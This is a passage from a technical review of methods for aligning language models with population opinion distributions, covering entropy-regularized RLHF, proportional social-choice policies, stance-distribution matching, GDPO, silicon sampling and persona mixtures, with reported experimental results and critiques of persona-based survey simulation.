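The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ have the same expected value for every policy, so they don't affect the optimum. That leaves $-\log\pi$, whose expected value is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its answers are. Matching regularization therefore maximizes reward plus entropy. Reinforcement learning has long used entropy bonuses with an adjustable weight, but here the weight has to be exactly 1.

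The method fails when applied directly to text. Almost all possible token strings are gibberish, and an entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over them. OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, stopped producing readable sentences. Its perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was about 2,344 after this training, versus about 7 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to replies that are reasonably likely under the base policy, and keep the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

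They tested this conditional version on a public dataset of human preferences, measuring the KL divergence between the model's relative probabilities for two replies and the reward model's preference between them. Compared with standard RLHF, the divergence fell 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. Both remained above zero, the score for an exact match. Llama-2-7B's replies also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average, and its perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The benchmark is the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that either model came closer to a real population.

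### Proportional shares from pairwise comparisons

When there are more than two options, a policy that exactly matches the reward model may still give the wrong shares. A population's answer shares depend on each person's favourite among all the options, and preference data, which records which of two replies a judge likes better, may not be enough to identify those favourites.

Suppose residents rank a tram, a bus lane and a cycle lane. In one city, half rank them in that order and half in the reverse order, so the bus lane is nobody's favourite. In another, half rank the bus lane first, the tram second and the cycle lane third, and the other half rank them in reverse, so the tram is nobody's favourite. In both cities, residents split 50–50 on every pair of projects, so no method that uses only these splits can tell the cities apart.

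Kim and colleagues use the axioms of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, to work out what a method can still guarantee. Two of their four axioms, monotonicity and Pareto efficiency, are standard. Monotonicity requires that an option never loses probability because people rank it higher. Pareto efficiency requires the policy to favour one option over another if everyone prefers the first.

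The other two axioms are new. Let $w_k$ be the share of people whose favourite is option $k$. Population-proportional alignment requires $\pi(k)\ge a\,w_k$ for every option, where $a$ is a positive number that may depend on the population. At $a=1$, every option gets exactly its share. Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If the supporters of option $k$ lie, the probability of $k$ must not exceed $\gamma_1 w_k+\gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two constants sum to 1. So a group can make its option certain only if it is the whole population.

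RLHF without a KL penalty violates both new axioms. So does Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons. With two options, both methods give all the probability to whichever option the majority prefers, however small the majority. A rule called random dictatorship satisfies all four axioms perfectly. It draws one person at random and returns that person's favourite option, much like a persona mixture with a persona for every resident. But it requires more information than pairwise comparisons provide, as the two cities illustrate.

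The proposed method starts from an upper bound. Everyone whose favourite is option $i$ prefers it to each rival, so $w_i$ can't exceed $u_i$, the smallest share of people who prefer $i$ in any of its comparisons. The policy then gives each option a probability proportional to its bound:

$$\pi(i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

With two options, the policy matches the population exactly. If 62% prefer the ban and 38% prefer no ban, it picks the ban 62% of the time and no ban 38%. In the example of the two cities, every $u_i$ is 0.5, so the policy picks each project a third of the time, although the true shares are a half, a half and zero. Each project still gets at least two-thirds of its true share.

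Kim and colleagues prove that the policy satisfies all four axioms. Under the manipulation axiom, a group with 38% of the population could never raise its option above 69%. They also prove that, with $M$ options, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every option more than $2/M$ of its share in every population. With ten options, that is 20% of its share. They further prove that no method can satisfy proportional alignment while always choosing a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others in a majority vote. They add a parameter that moves the policy gradually from proportional shares towards the majority's choice.

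Their experiments show this trade-off. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, RLHF's choice beat a random film in 78% of comparisons but gave some films none of their share. The proportional policy won 60% of comparisons and gave every film at least 49% of its share. The result was much weaker when they fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 1,000 simulated people's preferences among ten colours. The proportional policy gave its worst-served colour only 9% of its share, though DPO gave its own almost none.

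A developer with survey data can avoid much of this difficulty. The survey records how many people chose each answer, so the developer doesn't have to infer the shares from comparisons. The remaining problem is to make a model reproduce them.

### Setting the target directly

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for the mix of its outputs. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies and a program sorts them into categories. In the simplest version, the reward for a reply is the target share of its category minus the category's share in the group. If 13 of 16 replies support the ban and the target is 62%, each supporting reply gets 0.62 − 0.81 = −0.19, and each opposing reply gets +0.19. Versions that derive the reward from the KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence came closer to matching uneven targets.

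The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, and tested languages rather than opinions. The model had to solve mathematics problems while dividing its solutions among five human languages, or programming problems while dividing them among five programming languages. When trained for correctness alone, the model settled on one language, Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and Spanish on the other. When the target was an even split, the new method kept the Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.008 on both sets, where 0 is a perfect match and 0.69 is the maximum. Its accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than after training for correctness alone. Opinion questions may not involve this loss, because they have no correct answer.

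Training one policy to match a population would risk losing rare categories. In some runs, a category that should have been common fell below 2% of replies. Once every reply in a group belongs to the same category, all of them earn the same reward, so the reward gives the model no incentive to produce the missing category again. Even if the model matched the population perfectly, a view held by 5% of people would be absent from 44% of groups of 16 replies. The researchers first had to train the model on examples in all five languages, because it otherwise wrote nearly all its mathematics in English.

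### Stance-distribution matching

Dierking and colleagues combine a direct target with ordinary preference training, partly because preference training improves replies and simply weakening it would lose some of that benefit. In other experiments in the same paper, training models towards one side of a dispute also made them worse at taking the other side on request.

Suppose every reply $y$ expresses one stance $\tau(y)$, such as support for the ban or opposition to it. A policy $\pi$ then produces stance $s$ with some probability $p^\pi(s)$, the total probability of all replies that express it. The developer chooses a target distribution $q$ over stances and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and solves

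$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p^\pi\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon.$$

Write $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$ for the best policy without the constraint, which is the $\pi_\beta$ derived earlier, and $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ for its stance shares. Since $J(\pi)$ falls as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{RLHF}})$ rises, the problem is to find the policy closest to $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$ that meets the target. That divergence splits into two parts:

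$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=\mathrm{KL}(p^\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{RLHF}})+\sum_s p^\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

One part measures how far the stance shares have moved, and the other how much the replies within each stance have changed. The constraint concerns only the shares, so the best policy leaves the replies within each stance alone. This is the first theorem. If $p^*$ denotes the stance shares of the best policy,

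$$\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y)\,\frac{p^*(\tau(y))}{p_{\text{RLHF}}(\tau(y))}.$$

The probability of every reply with the same stance is multiplied by the same factor. If RLHF produces 99.3% support and the required share is 62%, each supporting reply becomes about 0.62 times as likely, and each opposing reply about 57 times as likely. An opposing reply that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely.

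The second theorem gives the shares themselves. When the constraint matters and the tolerance is above zero,

$$p^*(s)\propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta},$$

where the tolerance determines the positive number $\eta$. The solution lies between the RLHF shares and the target, but it interpolates between them by multiplication, which favours the extreme distribution. With 99.3% and 62% as the endpoints, $\alpha=0.5$ still gives 94% support, and even $\alpha=0.9$ gives 72%. If the RLHF policy already satisfies the constraint, nothing changes.

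A strict limit is impractical to enforce during training, so Dierking and colleagues replace it with a penalty, $\frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(p^\pi\|q)$. They prove that with $\eta$ fixed, no stance in the target disappears, however large $\beta$ becomes. A stance's share may still end up well below its target. If $\eta=1$ and the reward for the best supporting reply is 1 higher than for the best opposing one, support approaches 82% instead of 62%.

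### An optimal single policy is a mixture

With zero tolerance, the stance shares have to equal the target, and the first theorem becomes

$$\pi^*(y)=\sum_s q(s)\,\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y\mid s).$$

This is a mixture with one component for each stance, weighted by the target shares. Each component is the RLHF policy restricted to replies that express that stance. In principle, a developer could sample from the mixture without training another model, by drawing "support" with probability 0.62 or "oppose" with probability 0.38, then running the RLHF model until a reply takes the chosen side. Since only 0.7% of the RLHF model's replies oppose, an opposing reply would take about 150 attempts on average. A single policy trained to produce the same distribution needs one attempt per reply.

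The loss in the training objective is $\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_{\text{RLHF}})$. In the example where the two answers differ in reward by 1 and $\beta=5$, it is about 0.25, a quarter of that difference. The loss grows as the target moves away from the answers the reward model scores highly.

Each component is a stance on one question, not a persona. A persona can support the ban with probability 0.8 and oppose it otherwise, but a stance component always takes the same side. It also carries no information about the respondent's other views. If the model answers each question in a new conversation, support for the ban and support for a night curfew will be independent, even if the model matches the population's share on both. One policy and a mixture are therefore not sharply opposed mathematically, but a mixture of stances is still different from a mixture of personas.

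The preliminary test of the method departs from the theory. One language model judges whether a question is relevant to the disputed value, and another places each reply on a seven-point scale between the value's two poles. The shares come from a running count over many questions, because estimating them for each question would take too many samples. The theorems don't cover updates to this count or errors by the judges.

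Two runs started from Llama3-8B-SFT, a model without preference training. They used open-ended questions about everyday decisions, based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework of cultural values. Each run rewarded one pole of one value dimension and set a target distribution on another. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 on attitudes to hierarchy and from 1.12 to 0.67 on individualism. The model's preference for the rewarded pole rose from 43% to 97% in one run and from 82% to 91% in the other.

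The method can therefore move a distribution towards a target while reward training continues, but neither run came close to matching its target exactly. On individualism, most of the gain came from fewer neutral answers, which fell from 24% to 14%, and the two objectives partly conflicted on questions that involved both values. The targets were also artificial two-peaked distributions, so a test against a real population's answers would be more informative about survey simulation.

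### Drawing a belief before the reply

Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) makes the latent variable explicit. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, train one model to write a belief first, such as a marker for "very bad job", and then a reply that expresses it. (Group Preference Optimization is a different method.) The system uses one network and one prompt, but it samples from a mixture in which beliefs replace personas and the model's own belief probabilities are the weights.

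The training loss has a term for each step. The calibration term compares the probabilities of the belief tokens with the survey shares $p^*$:

$$\ell_{\text{cal}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(b_{[0]}\mid x),\,p^*\big)-\log p_\theta(b\mid x).$$

$p_\theta$ stands for the model's probabilities, $b_{[0]}$ is the belief's token, and $b$ is the token and its description in words. The second part trains the model to write the whole belief correctly. On a question about the European Union's response to climate change, for example, the target shares were 6% for "very good job", 56% for "somewhat good job", 24% for "somewhat bad job", 8% for "very bad job" and 6% for no answer.

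The preference term is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt:

$$\ell_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(y_c\mid b_c)-s(y_r\mid b_c)\big).$$

Here $b_c$ is the belief that the preferred reply $y_c$ expresses, and $s(y\mid b_c)$ is DPO's implied score for a reply when the prompt includes that belief. When one person prefers a favourable reply and another prefers a critical one, ordinary DPO pushes the same probabilities in opposite directions, and the more common preference prevails. During training, Yao and colleagues saw the preferred reply's advantage grow for majority views and become steadily more negative for minority views. Adding the belief to the prompt removes the conflict, because the model learns to score the favourable reply higher after a favourable belief and the critical reply higher after a critical one.

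The main test uses survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA. GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions and wrote replies for each answer, and the researchers trained separate models on the share of people who chose each answer in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' belief probabilities and the survey shares, where lower is better.

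| Model and country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |
| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers in their survey proportions, already calibrates it well. DPO then undoes much of that calibration, while GDPO improves it. When Yao and colleagues trained with each GDPO term separately, the calibration term accounted for most of the improvement, and the preference term alone did not calibrate the model effectively. This is good evidence for including the target distribution in the loss, but weaker evidence that matching a distribution requires preference training.

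The distances in the table also describe only the belief tokens. GPT-4o judged that 58% of the US Pythia model's replies contained the opinion in the belief that preceded them, better than the 47% for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Because the other 42% did not, the distribution of opinions in the replies could differ from the distribution in the beliefs by a total variation distance of up to 0.42.

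GDPO also had the lowest distance of the three methods on Amazon film reviews, where the belief was a rating from 1 to 5 and the reply was the review. Real customers wrote these reviews, so the advantage isn't confined to text written by GPT-3.5. But both trained models were small and old by 2026. GPT-2 Large, for example, dates from 2019 and has 774 million parameters. GPT-4o did much worse than the trained models, with a distance of 0.528 on the US questions, but it had only five examples in its prompt and no training on the task, so its result is weak evidence of what a larger model could achieve with GDPO.

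Yao and colleagues trained a separate model for each country, so serving many groups this way would require many models, which a single policy was supposed to avoid. The method also needs data that labels the belief behind each reply. Survey answers and star ratings supply such labels, but most preference datasets don't. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring the missing beliefs with stance-detection software, which would add its own errors to the target.

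### What an individual user gains

Someone who asks an assistant about the fireworks ban just once sees only one reply, and a calibrated policy samples the stance of that reply at random. The next person may get "oppose" instead of "support" for reasons unrelated to the person or the question, and asking again may produce the opposite view. For this user, an even-handed summary or an answer that fits their own values would probably be more helpful.

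Dierking and colleagues reply that the target can apply to many prompts together. The model has to express the various perspectives in the right proportions across all the questions that raise the same underlying value, but it can answer any one question the same way each time. For example, it could consistently favour individual freedom on one question and collective responsibility on another, so that neither outlook dominates what the public hears. Matching the target across pooled questions is also a weaker requirement than matching it on each question. Because KL divergence is convex, the divergence of the pooled shares from the target is never larger than the average divergence on the separate questions, so a policy that meets the target on every question also meets it overall.

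Pooling opinions across questions addresses the complaint about arbitrary replies, but it loses the accuracy on each question that survey researchers need. Suppose 62% of residents support the fireworks ban and 38% support a night curfew, so average support for the two restrictions is 50%. A model that always supports the ban and always opposes the curfew matches this average, yet its total variation distance from the residents is 0.38 on each question. Pooling suits an assistant whose developer wants to avoid promoting one outlook to millions of people. A simulated survey still needs a target for each question, and its replies should vary randomly because each one stands for a different respondent.

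## The case for drawing a persona first

If each reply in a simulated survey stands for a different respondent, it makes sense to choose the respondent before generating the reply. Few residents answer a pollster's question about the fireworks ban at random. Someone who supports the ban today will probably support it next week, and the 62–38 split exists because residents differ from one another. A persona mixture also produces the split through differences between personas, while a single policy has to reproduce it with random draws from one distribution.

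The design also keeps its assumptions visible, because anyone can compare the mixture weights with a census. If renters grow from 40% to 50% of the city, the researcher changes the weights, and simulated support for the ban falls from 62% to 57.5% without retraining. Each answer is recorded with the persona that gave it, so when the simulated total is wrong, a researcher can check homeowners and renters separately and see whether the error lies in a persona or in a weight. The basic method needs only prompts, so it works with commercial models that outsiders can't train.

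### Silicon sampling

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) simulated American voters with GPT-3, a base model from 2020. They assume that the model contains many response distributions and that a description of a person selects one. They use "algorithmic fidelity" to mean how closely the patterns in the model's answers match those in real subgroups.

Argyle and colleagues' method, silicon sampling, corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet aren't a representative sample. It uses a mixture of personas, each defined by a backstory, a short description of a voter. GPT-3's own mixture weights reflect whoever wrote its training text. Silicon sampling replaces those weights by drawing the backstories of respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running national survey, and uses the model only to predict the vote for each backstory.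 The correction works if the model gets the votes right for each backstory.

They turned each respondent's record into a first-person text with up to ten facts, including race, age, party, ideology and church attendance. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The table gives the Republican candidate's share of the two-party vote.

| Election | GPT-3 | Survey respondents |
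|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

The 2020 error is the largest, and GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. The more likely vote for each backstory also matched the real respondent's vote in 85% to 89% of cases, but the backstories included party identification, which probably explains much of this agreement. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for independents, where guessing would give about 50%.

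In another test, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and predicted the twelfth. The associations between the real answers and the predicted one were nearly as strong as in the human data. The average difference in Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.026. Because GPT-3 had eleven human answers to work from each time, this doesn't show that it could fill in a whole questionnaire consistently.

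### From attributes to answer shares

To use this design, a researcher chooses attributes, such as age and housing tenure, and draws personas from their joint distribution. Separate totals for each attribute are not enough. If 60% of residents own their home and 25% are under 30, independent draws would make 15% of the simulated city homeowners under 30. If the true figure is 5%, the simulation puts a fifth of its residents in the wrong combination of age and tenure. Copying whole records from a survey, as Argyle and colleagues did, avoids this error.

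A pool of personas from another source must be corrected to match the population. Hu, Xiao and colleagues, in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, have a language model write personas from people's social media histories and discard the poor ones. They then use importance sampling, which draws a persona more often if its type is under-represented in the pool and less often if it is over-represented. A type that makes up 10% of the pool but 20% of the population is drawn twice as often as it would be if every persona had an equal chance. They aim to match the population's distributions of psychological traits, such as the Big Five personality traits.

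The researcher next writes each persona into a prompt, asks the question, and either samples an answer or reads the answer probabilities, then takes a weighted average over personas. The average should not use only each persona's most likely answer, because then every homeowner would support the fireworks ban and every renter would oppose it.

### Learning the weights from text

The weights don't have to come from a census. Mixture-of-Personas, the system of Bui and colleagues, learns them from texts that a population has written, with no record of who wrote what. For a prompt $x$, it gives a reply $y$ the probability

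$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k \pi_k\sum_j \Omega_{kj}\;p_{\tau_k}(y\mid g_k,e_j,x).$$

Here $g_k$ is a persona description and $\pi_k$ is the probability of drawing it. Each exemplar $e_j$ is a real prompt with the reply someone wrote, and $\Omega_{kj}$ is the probability of drawing that exemplar given persona $k$. Each persona has its own learned sampling temperature $\tau_k$.

The personas come from the data. A sentence encoder converts each text into a vector, a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 100 groups, and a language model summarizes each group as a persona description. Two small networks, called gates, then weight the personas and exemplars. The persona gate scores each description by its similarity to the prompt and converts the scores into probabilities. The exemplar gate does the same for exemplars, using their similarity to both the prompt and the chosen persona.

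Training adjusts the gates to maximize the total log-probability of the real texts, $\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$, and leaves the language model unchanged. Each step raises the weight of a persona–exemplar pair if that pair makes the real text more probable than the whole mixture does. With 100 personas and 1,000 exemplars, an exact calculation would take 100,000 model runs per text, so the system evaluates only the four pairs with the highest weights. It also removes each text from the exemplars while predicting that text, since otherwise the gates could learn to copy it.

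Bui and colleagues tested the system with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on news articles, restaurant reviews and film reviews. They used two measures to compare 5,000 generated texts with real ones. Fréchet distance (FID) measures how much the two sets of text vectors differ in mean and spread, so lower is better. MAUVE measures how much the two distributions overlap, so higher is better, with a maximum of 1.

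| Texts | FID, best rival | FID, mixture | MAUVE, best rival | MAUVE, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News articles | 1.98 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Yelp reviews | 1.77 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 3.53 | 1.13 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.48 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

The gains are large, but most of them don't come from the persona descriptions. Without exemplars, the FID on news articles rose from 0.95 to 3.69, slightly worse than the 3.54 for a plain prompt with no personas. The personas did help when exemplars were included. The FID was higher, at 1.67, with personas that GPT-4 had written without seeing the dataset, and 1.81 when the system picked personas at random and matched exemplars to them by similarity. The trained gates also worked on other models without retraining, and the FID was even lower on Gemma 2 9B, at 0.49.

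None of these tests used opinion surveys. Learned weights also lose some of the transparency that makes personas attractive. A weight of 0.05 means that a persona helps predict the texts, not that 5% of the population resembles it. If two personas produce similar text, training can shift weight between them with almost no effect on the fit.

### Fitted ensembles and measured values

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, require only that some weighted combination of personas reproduce the public's answers, so a persona need not correspond to any real group. Their system first has a language model write up to 300 persona profiles from a bank of attributes such as ideology and cognitive biases. It generates more of the kinds of persona whose answers vary most, without using any human answers.

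The system then fits the weights $w_j$ to survey results. Let $r_{ik}$ be the share of the public choosing option $k$ on question $i$, and let $d_{j,ik}$ be 1 if persona $j$ chooses it and 0 otherwise. The fit minimizes

$$\sum_{i,k}\Big(r_{ik}-\sum_j w_j\,d_{j,ik}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_j|w_j|,$$

with a further penalty that keeps the predicted shares for each question adding up to about one. The term with $\alpha$ pushes many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a small ensemble.

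On 14 Pew surveys, a weighted ensemble of personas played by Gemini 2.0 Flash had a mean squared error of 0.014 on questions not used to fit the weights, or roughly 12 percentage points per answer option. A pool of profiles based on US census data, also with fitted weights, had an error of 0.029. On one survey about science, fitting the weights reduced the error from 0.033, for a plain average of the personas' answers, to 0.009.

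Wang, Khoo and Wang also took personas generated for the United States and refitted only their weights to Hong Kong's answers. On average, these personas predicted those answers better than personas generated for Hong Kong did. The local personas won more often on questions where the two places differ most.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos et al., 2026) instead bases each persona on a real person. The researchers rewrite a respondent's answers to ten World Values Survey questions that political scientists use to map cultures, turning each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". The model then answers other survey questions as that respondent, and the researchers average its probabilities over many respondents.

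Tests of value personas covered ten countries and recent models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. For most pairs of model and country, these personas predicted the country's average answers better than a country label or a demographic persona did. The gains were largest in countries such as Ghana, where the other prompts did worst. Prediction error fell quickly with the first few personas and then levelled off, so the method may not need thousands of model calls.

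The simulated answers still varied less than real ones. Raising the temperature adds variety, but on a rating scale it also moves the average. On a four-point scale, probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 have a mean of 1.36, and a temperature of 2 moves it to 1.73. Abels and colleagues correct for this by using

$$q_k\propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the original probability of option $k$, $r_k$ is its position on the scale, $T$ is the temperature, and $\beta$ takes whatever value restores the original mean. They choose $T$ using the other questions in the survey. The corrected spread is much closer to the human one, but the added variety comes from randomness in the answers, while the argument for personas is that variety comes from differences between people.

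*Prompts to Proxies* needs only published answer shares, but its weights are weak evidence of who lives in the population. The paper proves that if demographic personas can reproduce a population's answers, other ensembles can too. Value personas keep the link to real respondents but require individual survey records.

### Which attributes help

Neither method takes its weights from a census, which points to a weakness in the case for personas. A census counts people by age, sex and housing tenure, but not by values or party loyalty. The attributes whose population shares are known most accurately may therefore predict opinion poorly, and the shares of better predictors have to come from a survey.

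In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested ways of choosing a persona's attributes. They used four surveys from the United States and Germany and six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. From each survey they took twenty questions, half with unusually varied answers and half with answers close to consensus. Each persona had five attributes, which could be drawn from any of the other answers in the survey.

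Choosing the five answers that correlate most strongly with the answer to be predicted was the best method and one of the simplest. It beat asking the language model which attributes mattered. The models' choices also varied between runs, though less so for larger models. Llama 3.3 70B, the most consistent, included its most frequent choice in only about 58% of runs.

With every selection method, prompts with personas produced answers that were on average closer to the real distribution than prompts without them. Persona prompts did better on contested questions than on questions close to consensus, and the reverse was true without personas. Fröhling and colleagues had expected this, because a model's default answer tends to be the majority view. When nearly everyone holds that view, a persona's attributes can only pull the model's answers away from it.

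The winning method is limited because a researcher needs people's answers to the question the simulation is supposed to predict in order to calculate the correlations. For a new question, Fröhling and colleagues suggest using data on a similar one.

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. They gave two models up to eight demographic attributes of each American respondent to the World Values Survey and asked 31 questions. Llama-2-13B matched the respondent's own answer 36.6% of the time with these personas and 37.0% without them. Qwen3-4B matched it 39.8% of the time with personas and 39.1% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, and random guessing matched 27.3% of the time. The largest changes tended to occur in small demographic groups.

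This is weak evidence about answer shares, because the test scored individual matches. If 62% of people support the fireworks ban, a model that always answers "support" matches 62% of them. A model that randomly answers "support" 62% of the time matches only 53%, even though its answer shares are exactly right. The result is stronger evidence that eight demographic facts do little to help a small model predict what a particular person thinks. It doesn't contradict the findings of Fröhling and colleagues, whose personas could include closely related opinions.

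A single well-chosen fact can help a lot. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But even with a newer model, GPT 5.4, both versions of silicon sampling in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones.

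### More detail can change the answer

Adding attributes can also make a simulation contradict itself. In a real survey, the share of women who hold an opinion is the weighted average of the shares among Catholic women, Protestant women and so on. This is the law of total probability, which every persona mixture relies on. A language model receives a separate prompt for each persona, and its answers need not satisfy this law.

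In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 about abortion, using personas with zero to four attributes, and combined the answers with ANES population weights. When the personas specified at most sex, race and education, the most common answer from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B was that abortion should always be available as a personal choice. About half of the real respondents agreed. Adding religion, which made 395 personas, changed the most common answer to allowing abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger, which only 23% of respondents had chosen.

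The models probably overestimated how strongly religion predicts views on abortion. For GPT-4, the expected rate of agreement with real women fell from about 0.50 with the one-attribute persona "female" to about 0.35 when averaged over detailed female personas. Results were more consistent on a question about immigration, but largely because the models gave nearly every persona the same answer.

Better weights can't always repair this kind of error. Suppose a model estimates support for the fireworks ban at 35% when told only that the resident is a renter, but at 20% for young renters and 30% for older ones. Any weighted average of the two age groups lies between 20% and 30%, so no mixture of ages gives 35%. The estimate for renters therefore depends on how much detail the researcher includes in the prompts. A researcher who tries several levels of detail and reports the result that looks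 best could reach almost any conclusion within the range of estimates.

A proponent can respond by fixing the level of detail in advance and checking it on questions with known answers, since one level may be accurate even if the model is inconsistent across levels. *Prompts to Proxies* avoids part of the difficulty by using fitted weights, which don't require a persona to answer as its real counterparts would. The weights would still need refitting if the prompts changed.

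### The flattening objection

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson object to using demographic identities as prompts. They recruited 3,200 people and, for each of 16 identities, compared free-text answers from members of the group, outsiders imitating the group, and four language models told to speak as a member. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two 7-billion-parameter models, all from 2023.

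For several groups, the models' answers were more like outsiders' imitations of the group than its members' own answers. When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the personas for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The count was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 talked about being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect didn't appear when the models judged whether a message was toxic or rephrased it positively.

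The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members on nearly every measure. In 100 replies, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five points on a rating scale. This is a central problem for the persona design, because a mixture of personas that each repeat one opinion leaves out the disagreement within groups.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that both problems are inherent in how developers train language models. Their explanation of the imitation effect is plausible. Online text rarely states its author's identity, and when a text does mention a group, the writer may well not belong to it. They attribute flattening, less convincingly, to training losses such as cross-entropy, which they say reward the likelier output. But cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities equal the real share of each output, so it rewards the right amount of variety.

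Li and colleagues make a similar argument and prove that always giving the most common answer maximizes the chance of matching a random person. Their proof is correct, but pretraining doesn't maximize that chance. Preference training, which does sharpen distributions, is a more likely cause of the flattening. It may not be the only one, since one of the flattened models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was tuned on data with alignment material removed.

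Proponents can reduce the damage in several ways. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson themselves found that a name such as Darnell Pierre often produced answers closer to those of real Black men than the label "Black man" did. Raising the temperature was less useful, because GPT-4 became incoherent at 1.4 and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of four measures. When the aim was only a wide range of answers, personas built from hobbies, pets and other everyday details did at least as well as demographic ones on most of the models.

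Value personas avoid demographic labels, but they can still produce stereotypes. A model told that someone opposes homosexuality may give that person a whole set of conservative views. Abels and colleagues therefore word each descriptor to discourage such inferences, and descriptors without this wording predicted real answers less accurately. Fröhling and colleagues argue that choosing attributes beyond demographics also reduces the risk of treating people as examples of a category.

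Greater accuracy would answer only part of the objection. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point to a long history of outsiders speaking for disabled people and other marginalized groups, and even an accurate simulation would leave those people out of the study. They are more willing to accept simulated respondents as a supplement, for example in a pilot study or when the questions might distress participants. Argyle and colleagues also suggest using silicon samples to test questions and hypotheses before surveying real people.

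## Training a model to answer for many groups

A persona prompt can only draw on what a model already associates with a group, and some of the text behind those associations comes from outsiders. Training on survey results instead teaches the model to match the share of the group's own members who gave each answer, including minority answers. Unlike GDPO, which trained a separate model for each country, the methods below use one model for many groups. Each component of the mixture is that model with a different group label, or different examples, in its input.

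### Group Preference Optimization

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduces GPO, a method that infers a group's opinions from a few of its known answers. If a city knows how its students answered 15 questions about transport and noise but never asked them about the fireworks ban, GPO predicts what share of them would choose each answer about the ban.

The language model first converts each question, joined with one of its possible answers, into an embedding vector $x$, which is the average of the model's internal vectors for the tokens. The share of the group that chose the answer is $y$. For the whole city, $y$ would be 0.62 for the fireworks question followed by "support" and 0.38 for the same question followed by "oppose".

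A second, much smaller network, a six-layer transformer, makes the predictions. It takes a group's known pairs $(x,y)$, called the context, and predicts $y$ for other questions, called the targets. A softmax then turns the predictions for each question into shares that sum to one. The language model supplies the embeddings and never changes.

In each training step, the program picks a group $g$ at random and splits its $n$ pairs into $m$ context pairs and $n-m$ targets, keeping all the answers to one question on the same side. It then adjusts the small transformer's parameters $\theta$ to maximize

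$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\Big[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;x_{1:m},\,y_{1:m}\big)\Big].$$

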